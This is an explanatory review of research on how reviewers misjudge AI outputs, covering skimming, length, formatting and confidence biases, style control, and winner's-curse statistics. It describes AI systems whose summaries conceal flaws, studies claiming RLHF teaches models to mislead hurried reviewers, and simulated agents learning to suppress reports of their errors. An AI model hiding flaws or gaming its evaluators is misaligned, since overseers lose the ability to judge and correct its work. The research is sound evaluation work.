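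Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same error in an investment game where players could learn from other people's results. The error was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. A likely reason is that sophisticated investors avoid bad projects, so the visible results look better than those of a typical project.

In these economics experiments, participants judged numbers or played simple games. An expert reading a research proposal knows that proposals have weaknesses and may look for signs of them. But Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer chose what to show them. Reviewers of AI summaries don't, and a technical summary gives them much more to think about than four numbers do.

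### Reviewers without enough time

A reviewer can have the whole output and still not see all of it, because they run out of time or skip parts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, written by small language models before or after RLHF. People approved the outputs from after RLHF more often, and accepted more of the wrong ones, although these outputs were hardly any more correct. Lang and colleagues cite these results as evidence for the kind of deception their theorem describes.

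Later work has weakened that evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. After correcting and rerunning one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they add that their own evidence is not comprehensive. Whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead hurried reviewers therefore remains unsettled.

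The criticism is mainly about how the models learned, and it does less to weaken the study's findings about readers. Even with answers from the models before RLHF, people misjudged about two in five, when random guessing would have misjudged half. Most of them described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and Wen and colleagues paid them more for correct judgements. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, far more than most people can read in three minutes. The reviewers had access to everything they needed, but in practice they were judging from something closer to a summary.

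### Reviewers who know each system's habits

A good objection to the example of A and B is that reviewers would make no error on average if they knew how often each system's silent summaries concealed a flaw. They would value A's silent summaries at 10, since A reports every flaw, and B's at 6. They would then score A at 7.6 and B at 6.0 on average, as they should. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that the average apparent score equals the average deserved score if the reviewer knows a system's policy and how its actions lead to results, and updates beliefs correctly from what the log or summary shows.

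The reviewer can still be wrong about every individual output. They would give each of B's outputs a 6, when half deserve a 10 and half a 2. These errors cancel out only in the average. A reviewer who knew this much could state each system's expected score without seeing anything.

Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. For an evaluation, the conditions are also close to circular, because a reviewer who already knew how good the outputs of A and B were would not need the summaries. The reply is more persuasive if the knowledge comes from somewhere else, such as an earlier audit, because rough knowledge would be enough. Reviewers who trusted A completely would rank the two correctly as long as they believed that more than 30% of B's silent summaries concealed a flaw. The true figure is 50%, so they could underestimate it considerably and still get the ranking right.

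Blind review removes even this possibility, because reviewers who can't tell which system wrote a summary must assume that every silent summary is equally likely to hide a flaw. Suppose their estimate of that chance is accurate. Out of 100 outputs from each system, 170 have silent summaries, and 50 of those hide a flaw, so the chance is 29%. Reviewers would then value an output with a silent summary at 7.65, giving A an average of 5.95 and B an average of 7.65. Their scores are correct on average across the two systems, but they still rank B, the weaker system, first.

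Showing reviewers the systems' names and track records would fix this only if they used the information well. Enke's participants had everything they needed to correct for the missing numbers, and many still didn't. On Enke's scale of neglect, a reviewer at 0 would value B's silent summaries at 6, and a reviewer at 1 would take them at face value and value them at 10. Both would value A at 7.6, because its silent summaries don't leave out any problems. B would overtake A if average neglect were above 0.4, which is the bottom of the range Enke found. The comparison is rough because proposals aren't lists of numbers, but it suggests that telling reviewers about B's habits might not correct the ranking.

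Another option is to correct for reviewers' beliefs when analysing their choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated training cases, using an artificial reviewer and giving the program its exact beliefs. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the reviewer's limited view found it in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attributed one success to luck, because in theory the choices did not contain enough information to identify the best policy. In the remaining case, the agent still learned to suppress its errors.

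Even where this correction works, it only recovers what the reviewer values. In the example of A and B, everyone already agrees that a serious flaw lowers the score by eight points. But nobody knows how often B's outputs contain a serious flaw when their summaries mention none, and finding out requires checking some of the full outputs.

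## What reviewers read and which surface features sway them

Giving reviewers the full outputs helps only if they read them. Most preference studies record which output a reviewer chose but not how much of it the reviewer read, so a vote cast after reading one paragraph looks the same in the data as a vote cast after reading the whole output.

### Where readers stop

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded the reading as well as the choice. They took 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers and asked three people to judge which answer in each pair was more helpful. The screen blurred all the text, and participants had to move the mouse over a passage to read it. The resulting dataset is called PreferRead. Its answers are short, at about 135 words on average.

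Participants held the mouse over 55% of the words in the answers for at least 160 milliseconds, the minimum that counted as reading. They didn't necessarily miss the other 45%, since readers take in words like "the" at a glance. They skipped few words at the beginning of an answer and more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. They also went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, and to the rejected one in 25%. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people were confirming the quality of their choice more than checking the alternative for faults. People may also have come to prefer an answer partly because they had read more of it.

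Agreement between participants was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Pairs who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%, which is not a significant difference. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of judgements.

That is plausible for short chat answers, where one answer may be clearly worse by its second sentence. But agreement is a weak test of quality, because if everyone skips a last paragraph that contains an error, they can all agree and be wrong. The proposals from A and B are about seven times as long as these answers, and a proposal may well leave its risks and limitations until the end. On the other hand, some participants found that reading with the mouse slowed them down, so they may have skipped more than they normally would.

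Voters on public websites have even less reason to read answers to the end. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting instead.

### What the opening of an answer can predict

A *reward model* is an AI model trained on recorded preferences to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models get worse when the answers in their training data are cut down to the opening portion. With one dataset, a model trained on full answers was right 75.9% of the time on a standard test, and a model trained on the first 40% of each answer was right 76.4% of the time. Accuracy fell to 69.9% only when a quarter remained. With another dataset, keeping the first half raised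 accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%, while keeping the first third lowered it to 62.4%.

The first half of an answer contains most of what these reward models can use to predict a preference. This doesn't show that people stop reading halfway. An answer that starts well probably ends well too, so the same pattern could appear even if people read every word. The models were also small and may have made poor use of the later text.

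For A and B, the result gives some support to judging from opening lines when quality is even throughout, but not when a proposal has a strong introduction and an unworkable method. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened answers may improve test scores while moving models further from what people value.

### Choices that change on a second look

Even reviewers who read everything may choose differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal information about them, and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). The rate was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% where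 they had called it slightly better.

A reviewer who picks one answer 80% of the time and the other 20% would repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two reviewers with the same preferences would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement among researchers judging proposals may therefore come from inconsistency in each reviewer's own choices. The sample is too small to show how much. With 75 comparisons, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the range is probably wider because the same ten people made all the comparisons.

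Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that some recorded preferences are not preferences at all. They searched PRISM, a public dataset of scores for chatbot answers, for people who had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Among 44 cases in which a person's scores differed by at least 15 points, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, where the person had no real opinion but gave a score anyway. They classed another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Because the 44 cases include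 only scores that changed, these proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

Unstable choices can still be useful. Someone who picks A's proposal 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and enough votes will reveal it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and think people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. They are concerned about choices that vary for irrelevant reasons, such as wording or the order of the options.

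### Length

Research on this problem began with length. In 2023, Hu and colleagues found that excessive brevity was among the least favoured features when people compared summaries. More recent data show that length can have large effects. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on votes people cast during their own conversations with chatbots. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, people rating answers in Hindi judged the longer one more relevant 85.6% of the time, the highest rate for any language.

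The effect of length depends on the readers and the task. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Voters tended to prefer longer answers, but the effect was less than half as large when they had asked for a simple fact. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examined 12,249 preferences by 102 researchers between AI answers to scientific questions, and found that length had no significant effect. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest difference in length between chosen and rejected answers.

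Asking reviewers what they value won't reliably reveal which surface features sway them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the PRISM data, in which 1,396 people first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, then scored real answers. Length, formatting and refusal wording, which the survey never mentioned, were at least as closely related to the scores as the researchers' text-based measures of the qualities it did mention. People who specifically asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, but reviewers' general priorities didn't predict how much length would matter to them.

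The usual adjustment is *style control*. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it to that site in August 2024. They added the style of the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_X − ξ_Y + γz))

z = (length of X's answer − length of Y's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

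γ measures how strongly voters favour length, and it is estimated from the votes at the same time as the systems' strengths. Dividing the length gap by the two answers' combined length makes a 20-token gap matter more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists.

Suppose X and Y are equally strong, but X's answer has 300 tokens and Y's has 200, so z is 0.2. If γ is 2, X gets a bonus of 0.4 and wins 60% of the votes. The ordinary formula would treat this as a difference in strength, whereas style control attributes it to length. Separating the two effects requires votes in which z varies, either between X and Y or among other systems. A public site with many models can provide such votes. Ten proposals each from A and B would give a very imprecise estimate of γ.

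Style control can change a ranking considerably. When Li and colleagues introduced it, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In Scale AI's ranking, controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

Whether these changes are improvements depends on why people choose longer answers. A longer answer may explain more or cover a case that the shorter one misses, and subtracting the effect of length would then lower a system's score for being thorough. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because they used ordinary votes rather than an experiment that varied length while holding quality constant. Scale AI found a relationship that is similarly hard to interpret. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after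 adjustment for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but says that something it didn't measure could also be responsible.

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) introduced a different approach in July 2026. It used AI agents to check more than two million factual claims in the answers and found only a weak positive correlation between a model's popularity and its accuracy. Users can now view a ranking based by default 25% on factual accuracy and 75% on human votes. Arena says that rewarding style is not wrong, because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job. It checks for mistakes directly because an attractive answer can hide them.

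Arena's accuracy score addresses one objection to long answers without penalising length itself. Answers on the main site contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of all claims were true, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers. At the same accuracy, an answer with twice as many claims would contain twice as many false ones, yet voters might see it as more complete. However, Arena averages accuracy over an answer's claims, so an answer with one true claim gets a higher accuracy score than one with nine true claims and one false one, and the human votes have to make up for that.

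For summaries, a strict word limit is simpler than any statistical correction. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested the effect of controlling length on AI judges. The longer of two news summaries won 74% of the time, although the average gap was only 13 or 14 words. When the researchers made every summary about a tenth as long as its article, the gap shrank to about one word and the longer summary won 57% of the time, though people may respond differently. A word limit also hides the length of the original outputs, so reviewers can't reward the extra detail in a long proposal or penalise its padding.

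### Formatting

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared how several traits of answers related to people's votes in Chatbot Arena. For each pair of answers, an AI model identified which had more of a given trait, and the researchers scored how well these labels matched voters' choices, from −1 to 1. A positive score means that voters tended to choose the answer with more of the trait.

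| Trait | Relationship with votes |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Votes were more closely related to formatting and length than to correctness. Formatting and length overlap, though, because answers with headings and lists are often longer. An AI model can also recognise a bulleted list more reliably than a factual error, which may make correctness look less important to voters than it was. Li and colleagues estimated the effects of length and formatting together and found that length mattered most, with formatting a distant second.

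Fewer studies directly compare formatted and plain text. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people each compared 30 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair had Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold text) and the other was in plain prose. They chose the formatted answer in 57% of the 60 judgements, which could easily be chance. Four of the five AI judges chose the formatted answer 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. A team that uses an AI judge may therefore give formatting much more influence than human reviewers would.

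Some differences in formatting have little to do with a system's ability. Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's o3 model often returned text without Markdown through its API. Adjusting for Markdown moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. A developer could probably have fixed much of the missing formatting with one instruction, so it would be odd to count it as a weakness in o3's reasoning.

In other cases the formatting is part of the work. Numbered steps make instructions easier to follow, and someone who has to use a report every day has good reason to prefer a well-organised one. Whether to standardise the formatting depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. The organiser can put every summary in the same plain layout if A and B are competing on the quality of their research ideas, but if the winner will write reports for clients, that would remove something the clients care about.

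### Confident tone

In the data from Findeis and colleagues, voters tended to choose the more confident answer and avoid the one that admitted more uncertainty, though both relationships were weaker than those for length and formatting. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, found that admitting limits was also among the least popular traits in older votes from the same site. They estimated that, between two otherwise equal answers, the one with fewer severe errors would win 63% of the time, while the one with fewer minor errors would win 49% of the time, which is no advantage.

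In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people also relied too heavily on confidently worded answers in every language tested, which put them at high risk of accepting wrong ones.

Confident wording is a poor reason to trust an AI model's answer. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) compared models' expressions of confidence with how often their answers were correct, and found the expressions unreliable. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models used the same expression at quite different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions. If system A writes "this may improve accuracy" and system B writes "this will improve accuracy", the difference may reflect the systems' writing habits more than the merits of their proposals.

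Arena's *sentiment control*, from 2025, adjusts for a related feature, emotional tone. An AI model classified answers on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After an adjustment for tone, emoji and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena said that Meta had customised that version of Llama 4 to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The adjustment doesn't cover confidence, because an answer in any emotional tone can express certainty or doubt.

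Extending style control to confidence would create a problem, because caveats often contain information. Suppose A's summary reports that its proposed method failed in a pilot study, while B's omits a similar failure. Treating A's caveat as style would stop it from counting against A, but it would also discard the most useful fact in either summary. It would be better to adjust how certain the summaries sound without changing the facts they report.

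### Visible citations

Citations should help reviewers by making claims easier to check, but voters may also reward them without checking. Miroyan and colleagues found that people preferred answers with more cited sources. For a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers used AI to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as much benefit as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. These are correlations, and the researchers say that controlled experiments are still needed.

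The researchers in the study by Hou and colleagues had different preferences. For each standard deviation of difference between two answers, the one with more varied citations was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while the one with more citations in total was 3.5 points less likely to win. Annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them showed the same pattern in a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons. They also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

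The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Someone who dislikes seeing one paper cited five times may still like seeing five different papers. Hou and colleagues separated the effect of repeated citations from the effect of additional sources, while Miroyan and colleagues measured the number of cited sources. The audiences also differed, and researchers are probably quicker than visitors to a public website to notice unnecessary citations.

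The regression method that adjusts for length can also adjust for citations. Hou and colleagues ranked the models after adjusting for citations, length and content, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the original, so these features changed the order only slightly. But adjusting for the number of citations counts good and bad ones alike. If the aim is to reward answers that people can verify, it makes more sense to check a sample of the citations, as Miroyan and colleagues did. Reviewers who have only a 100-word summary may not see the citations, or may see that a claim has one but be unable to follow it.

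### Why visible features may matter more in a summary

In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed the *evaluability hypothesis*, the idea that a feature influences a judgement more when people can easily tell whether it is good or bad. In one experiment, he asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only the intact dictionary offered more than people who saw only the torn one, since a torn cover is obviously bad but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, because they could now see that 10,000 was not very many.

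Placing two full proposals side by side should help reviewers in the same way, for instance by revealing that one has a much larger sample. Placing two 100-word summaries side by side can't reveal details they leave out, so a reviewer can compare tone, polish and the size of the promised result, but often not the soundness of the method.

These features could decide more comparisons even if reviewers gave them no more weight than before. Suppose A's proposal is better, and its quality adds 1 to A's advantage in the Bradley–Terry formula when reviewers see the full proposal. B's confident tone subtracts 0.4, leaving A with an advantage of 0.6 and a 65% chance of winning. If the summary hides most of the evidence of quality, so that quality adds only 0.2, the same tone reduces A's chance to 45%. The evaluability hypothesis suggests that reviewers would also give tone more weight, because they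 have little else to judge. If its effect doubled to 0.8, A's chance would fall to 35%.

Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on AI outputs. To test it, researchers could randomly assign reviewers to read either summaries or full outputs, change the tone of some of the texts, and measure whether tone affected the summary readers more.

The nearest evidence comes from AI judges. After Zarei and colleagues made the summaries equal in length, the order of the summaries began to affect the judges' choices. In up to 53% of pairs, one judge chose the summary in a particular position regardless of which model had written it. Zarei and colleagues think that judges rely on position when they can't find a clear difference in quality. This explanation fits the hypothesis, but it is uncertain because the affected pairs were hardly more similar than the others. It also may not apply to people,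 since de Langis and colleagues found that their participants had no preference for the first or second answer.

### When everyone sees the same summary

Suppose A's proposal is better than B's, and 60% of reviewers would choose it after reading both in full. Two reviewers would then agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which looks little better than chance. A majority of nine reviewers would still choose A's proposal about 73% of the time.

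Now suppose all nine read a summary that leaves out the main flaw in B's proposal, and as a result only 10% of reviewers choose A. Agreement rises to 82%, but a majority would choose A less than once in a thousand attempts. An organiser who looked only at agreement would trust the summaries more than the full proposals.

Surface features can raise agreement in the same way, because everyone can see them. In one dataset that Findeis and colleagues analysed, experts and non-experts judged the same answers. The relationship between votes and verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 for the two sets of expert votes, and 0.37 for both sets of non-expert votes. The experts preferred long answers slightly less than the non-experts did, but they still preferred them, so some of their agreement may reflect this shared preference.

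Giving reviewers different summaries of the same proposal would expose some of these errors. If one summary mentioned B's flaw and another left it out, reviewers would probably disagree, and the organiser would have a reason to check the full text. But if B's proposal never mentions the flaw, summaries based only on that text probably won't either, and the reviewers could still agree on the wrong answer.

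## Why the best of several outputs looks better than it is

Suppose system A writes ten proposals that all deserve a 6, and a reviewer scores each one from its 100-word summary. Some summaries make their proposal look better than it is, and others worse. If these errors have a standard deviation of one point, the ten scores will average about 6, but the highest will average about 7.5. A reviewer who picks the top proposal and reports its score will therefore overrate it by about 1.5 points on average, even though the summaries have no bias. This tendency for the highest-scoring candidate to be overrated is called the *winner's curse*.

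### How far the best of n stands out

The *order statistics* of n random values are those values sorted from smallest to largest. Best-of-n selection keeps the largest. For n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected value of the largest is m_n.

A single draw exceeds 1 only 16% of the time, but at least one of ten draws does so 82% of the time. To get the average of the largest draw, we weight every possible value x by how likely it is to be the largest:

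m_n = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of one draw at x, and Φ(x)^(n−1) is the chance that the other n − 1 draws are all lower. The factor n appears because any of the draws could be the largest. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives twice this integral, which is the expected gap between the largest and smallest draws, and notes that the integral has a closed form only up to n = 5. Larger values of n require numerical integration.

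The value of m_n is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Growth slows quickly, so going from one draw to ten adds 1.54 but going from ten to a hundred adds only 0.97. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* has a table up to n = 200 and warns against a common shortcut, √(2 ln n), an upper bound that is far too high for small samples. For ten draws, the shortcut gives 2.15 instead of 1.54.

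For any other normal distribution, the expected highest score is the mean plus m_n times the standard deviation. The scores of A's ten equally good proposals have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, so the highest score averages 6 + 1.54 = 7.54.

### The pick's score and its quality

Real proposals differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. Let the quality of a system's outputs, q, follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_q. As before, the score from a summary is

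s = q + b + e

where b is the summary shift and e is the summary noise, with standard deviation σ_e. Assume that the noise is also normal, and that it is independent of quality and from one output to the next. Summary scores then have a mean of μ + b and a standard deviation of √(σ_q² + σ_e²). The reviewer picks the output with the highest score, so

expected score of the pick = μ + b + m_n √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

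The first two terms are the score of an average output. The square root is the spread of the scores, which combines real differences and noise, and m_n is the number of spreads between the average score and the best of n scores.

The pick's quality takes one more step. Of the variation in scores, only a fraction reflects quality:

λ = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

This fraction is the *reliability* of the scores. An output whose score is some distance above average is, on average, only λ times that distance above average in quality, because part of its lead is luck. The reviewer chooses by score alone, so the same applies to the pick. Multiplying its expected lead by λ gives

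expected quality of the pick = μ + m_n σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

The shift b no longer appears because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which output comes first. Noise now appears only in the denominator, so with more noise the selected output looks better but is actually worse.

When μ and b are 0, σ_q and σ_e are both 1, and n is 10, the pick looks worth 1.54 × √2, or 2.18, on average. Half of the variation in scores is noise, so the pick's true value averages only 1.09. A reviewer who judged the full outputs without error would choose one worth 1.54 on average. On a ten-point scale where the average output deserves a 5 and one unit is one point, the pick looks like a 7.2 but deserves a 6.1, while the best of the ten deserves a 6.5.

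Picking from summaries is still much better than picking at random, which would give an expected quality of 0. Under this model, more candidates also help, although the benefit looks larger than it is. Going from ten candidates to twenty raises the pick's expected score by 0.46 but its expected quality by only 0.23.

### Overstatement and loss

In the example, the pick's score is 1.09 higher than its quality, and this gap is the *overstatement*. The pick is also 0.45 worse than the best output available, which is the *loss* (decision theorists call it regret). The table shows how both grow with noise when σ_q is 1 and n is 10.

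| Summary noise, σ_e | Pick's score | Pick's quality | Overstatement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 0.85 |

The average loss can't exceed 1.54, because even a random pick is worth 0, but the overstatement has no upper limit. Either can also occur almost without the other. In the opening example, all the proposals deserve a 6, so the reviewer loses nothing whichever one they choose, but overstates its quality by 1.54. A summary shift of one point would add one point to the overstatement and nothing to the loss. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI judges that choose among candidate answers.

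Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, link the two quantities in their study of companies that test several treatments and adopt the one with the best result. In the notation used here, their identity is

(s_pick − q_pick) = (s_pick − q_best) + (q_best − q_pick)

The left side is the overstatement, and the last term is the loss. The middle term is the pick's score minus the quality of the best output. In the example, 1.09 = 0.64 + 0.45, so the pick's score overstates the quality of the best output by 0.64 and the quality of the pick itself by 1.09.

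Which error matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A laboratory that wants to fund one good proposal cares about the loss and may not mind that the proposal's score was too high. An organiser who publishes the score as a measure of the system needs to know how much it is overstated, particularly if another system's score is overstated by a different amount. Berman and colleagues found that statistical corrections that do well for one of these goals can do poorly for another.

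### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that unbiased scores don't prevent this. They were writing about decision analysis, in which consultants estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option will tend to be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* and attributed it to picking the highest estimate rather than to bias in the estimates.

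Scores can be right on average even when the highest one is too high. Among ten equally good proposals with σ_e = 1, the top scorer's error averages +1.54 and the errors of the other nine average −0.17, so the errors cancel across all ten. A reviewer who keeps only the top scorer discards the nine scores that would have balanced its error.

The proof doesn't need normal distributions or independent errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in one line:

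s_pick − q_pick ≥ s_pick − q_best ≥ s_best − q_best

The pick has the highest score, so it scores at least as high as the truly best output, and its quality is no higher than that output's. The pick's score therefore overstates its quality by at least as much as the best output's score overstates its own. If scores are unbiased, the error in the best output's score averages zero, so the pick's overstatement must average zero or more.

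The size of the overstatement depends on how close the candidates are in true value. Smith and Winkler considered three options with equally spaced true values and unbiased, normally distributed estimates with a standard deviation of 1. With a gap of 1 between neighbouring options, the overstatement is 0.54. Their original paper gave 0.22 because a simulation error made the overstatement seem to shrink too quickly as the gap widened. They published a correction in 2007.

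| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overstatement | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, someone who picks the right option nearly three times in four still overestimates its value by about half a standard deviation. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) likewise note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the bias is largest when many candidates are closely matched. Ten proposals from one system on one topic are likely to be closely matched.

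The older name, winner's curse, comes from auctions. When companies bid for an oil field worth the same to all of them, the highest bidder tends to be one that overestimated the oil. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, points out that an accurate estimate makes a bidder less likely to win. Among ten bidders, one with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. The same can happen when proposals are judged by their summaries. If ten proposals are equally good and only one has a perfectly accurate summary, that proposal almost never wins.

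Selection can inflate a score even with only one candidate, if that candidate has to score above a threshold. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the example of a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. Developers who keep only changes that appear to help would reject it 84% of the time. When they accept it, they overestimate its effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average. An organiser who shortlists only proposals with summary scores above a threshold creates the same kind of error.

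### Measurements with AI systems

The formulas follow from their assumptions, but real scores may not satisfy those assumptions. Researchers have tested the formulas on AI outputs, but the noise in those experiments came from short tests or an imperfect judge, not from shortened outputs.

Hu and Tang let models from Alibaba's Qwen family rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model wrote four new versions, and the researchers scored every version on 600 questions not used in the rewriting process. They then simulated selection by choosing the version that scored best on a small part of those questions and checking it on the rest. When they used 16 questions to choose, the winner's real lead over the average version was only 1% to 51% of its apparent lead, depending on the Qwen model and the task. The normal model predicted this ratio, which corresponds to λ, with an average error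 of about six percentage points. This result supports the formulas well, at least where the noise comes from a small sample of questions.

The winner's curse also affects published rankings. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates that the top scores on 14 AI benchmarks are between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high.

Landesberg (2026) measured this loss in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. Compared with choosing at random, picking the top-scored output achieves an expected fraction σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²) of the gain from a perfect choice. This fraction equals the correlation between scores and quality. In the worked example it is 0.71, so choosing from summaries captures 71% of the possible gain (1.09 out of 1.54).

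Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each, and had GPT-5 score the answers from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of that correlation came from prompts on which all four answers were good or all four were bad. Choosing between answers to the same prompt depends on the correlation among those answers, which was only 0.27. The formula predicts that choosing by GPT-5's scores would achieve 27% of the possible gain, and it achieved 21%.

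Ties probably explain part of the shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same one in two-thirds of pairs, leaving the choice between them to chance. When Landesberg instead asked it which of two answers was better, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%. Those figures aren't comparable with the best-of-four result, because they are for choosing between two answers and some of the pairs were easy. But they show that a coarse scale can hide differences the judge can detect. Human reviewers who give whole-number scores out of ten may have the same problem.

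### Errors that all the outputs share

The formulas assume that each output's error is independent of the others. In practice, one reviewer may be in a generous mood when scoring all ten summaries, or one summariser may make every proposal sound bolder. Like b, this shared error doesn't affect which output comes first.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option looks too good on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the error in the chosen option's estimate averages zero.

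If the errors of any two outputs have a correlation of ρ, only the unshared part of the noise affects the choice, so we replace σ_e² in both formulas with (1 − ρ)σ_e². In the example with ten proposals, a correlation of 0.75 would reduce the pick's expected score from 2.18 to 1.72 and raise its expected quality from 1.09 to 1.38. Having one person score all of a system's summaries, on the same day and in the same way, can therefore lead to a better choice than sending each summary to a different person. However, the shared error can still push the published score up or down in any one session, and it cancels only on average over many sessions.

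### Quality and noise that aren't normal

The normal model depends only on the average and spread of quality, but the shape of the distribution can matter more. Suppose one set of ten proposals has nine that deserve a 5 and one that deserves a 9, while another set of ten has nine that deserve a 6 and one that deserves a 2. The averages are 5.4 and 5.6, and both sets have a standard deviation of 1.2. Suppose also that σ_e is 1.

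In the set with the outstanding proposal, the reviewer picks it 98% of the time. The pick deserves an 8.9 on average, and its score is less than 0.1 too high. In the set with the failure, the reviewer almost never picks the failure, but no proposal deserves more than a 6, and the pick scores 7.5. The normal formula gets the quality of both picks wrong. It predicts 6.8 for the first, which is far too low, and 7.0 for the second, which is at least 1 point too high.

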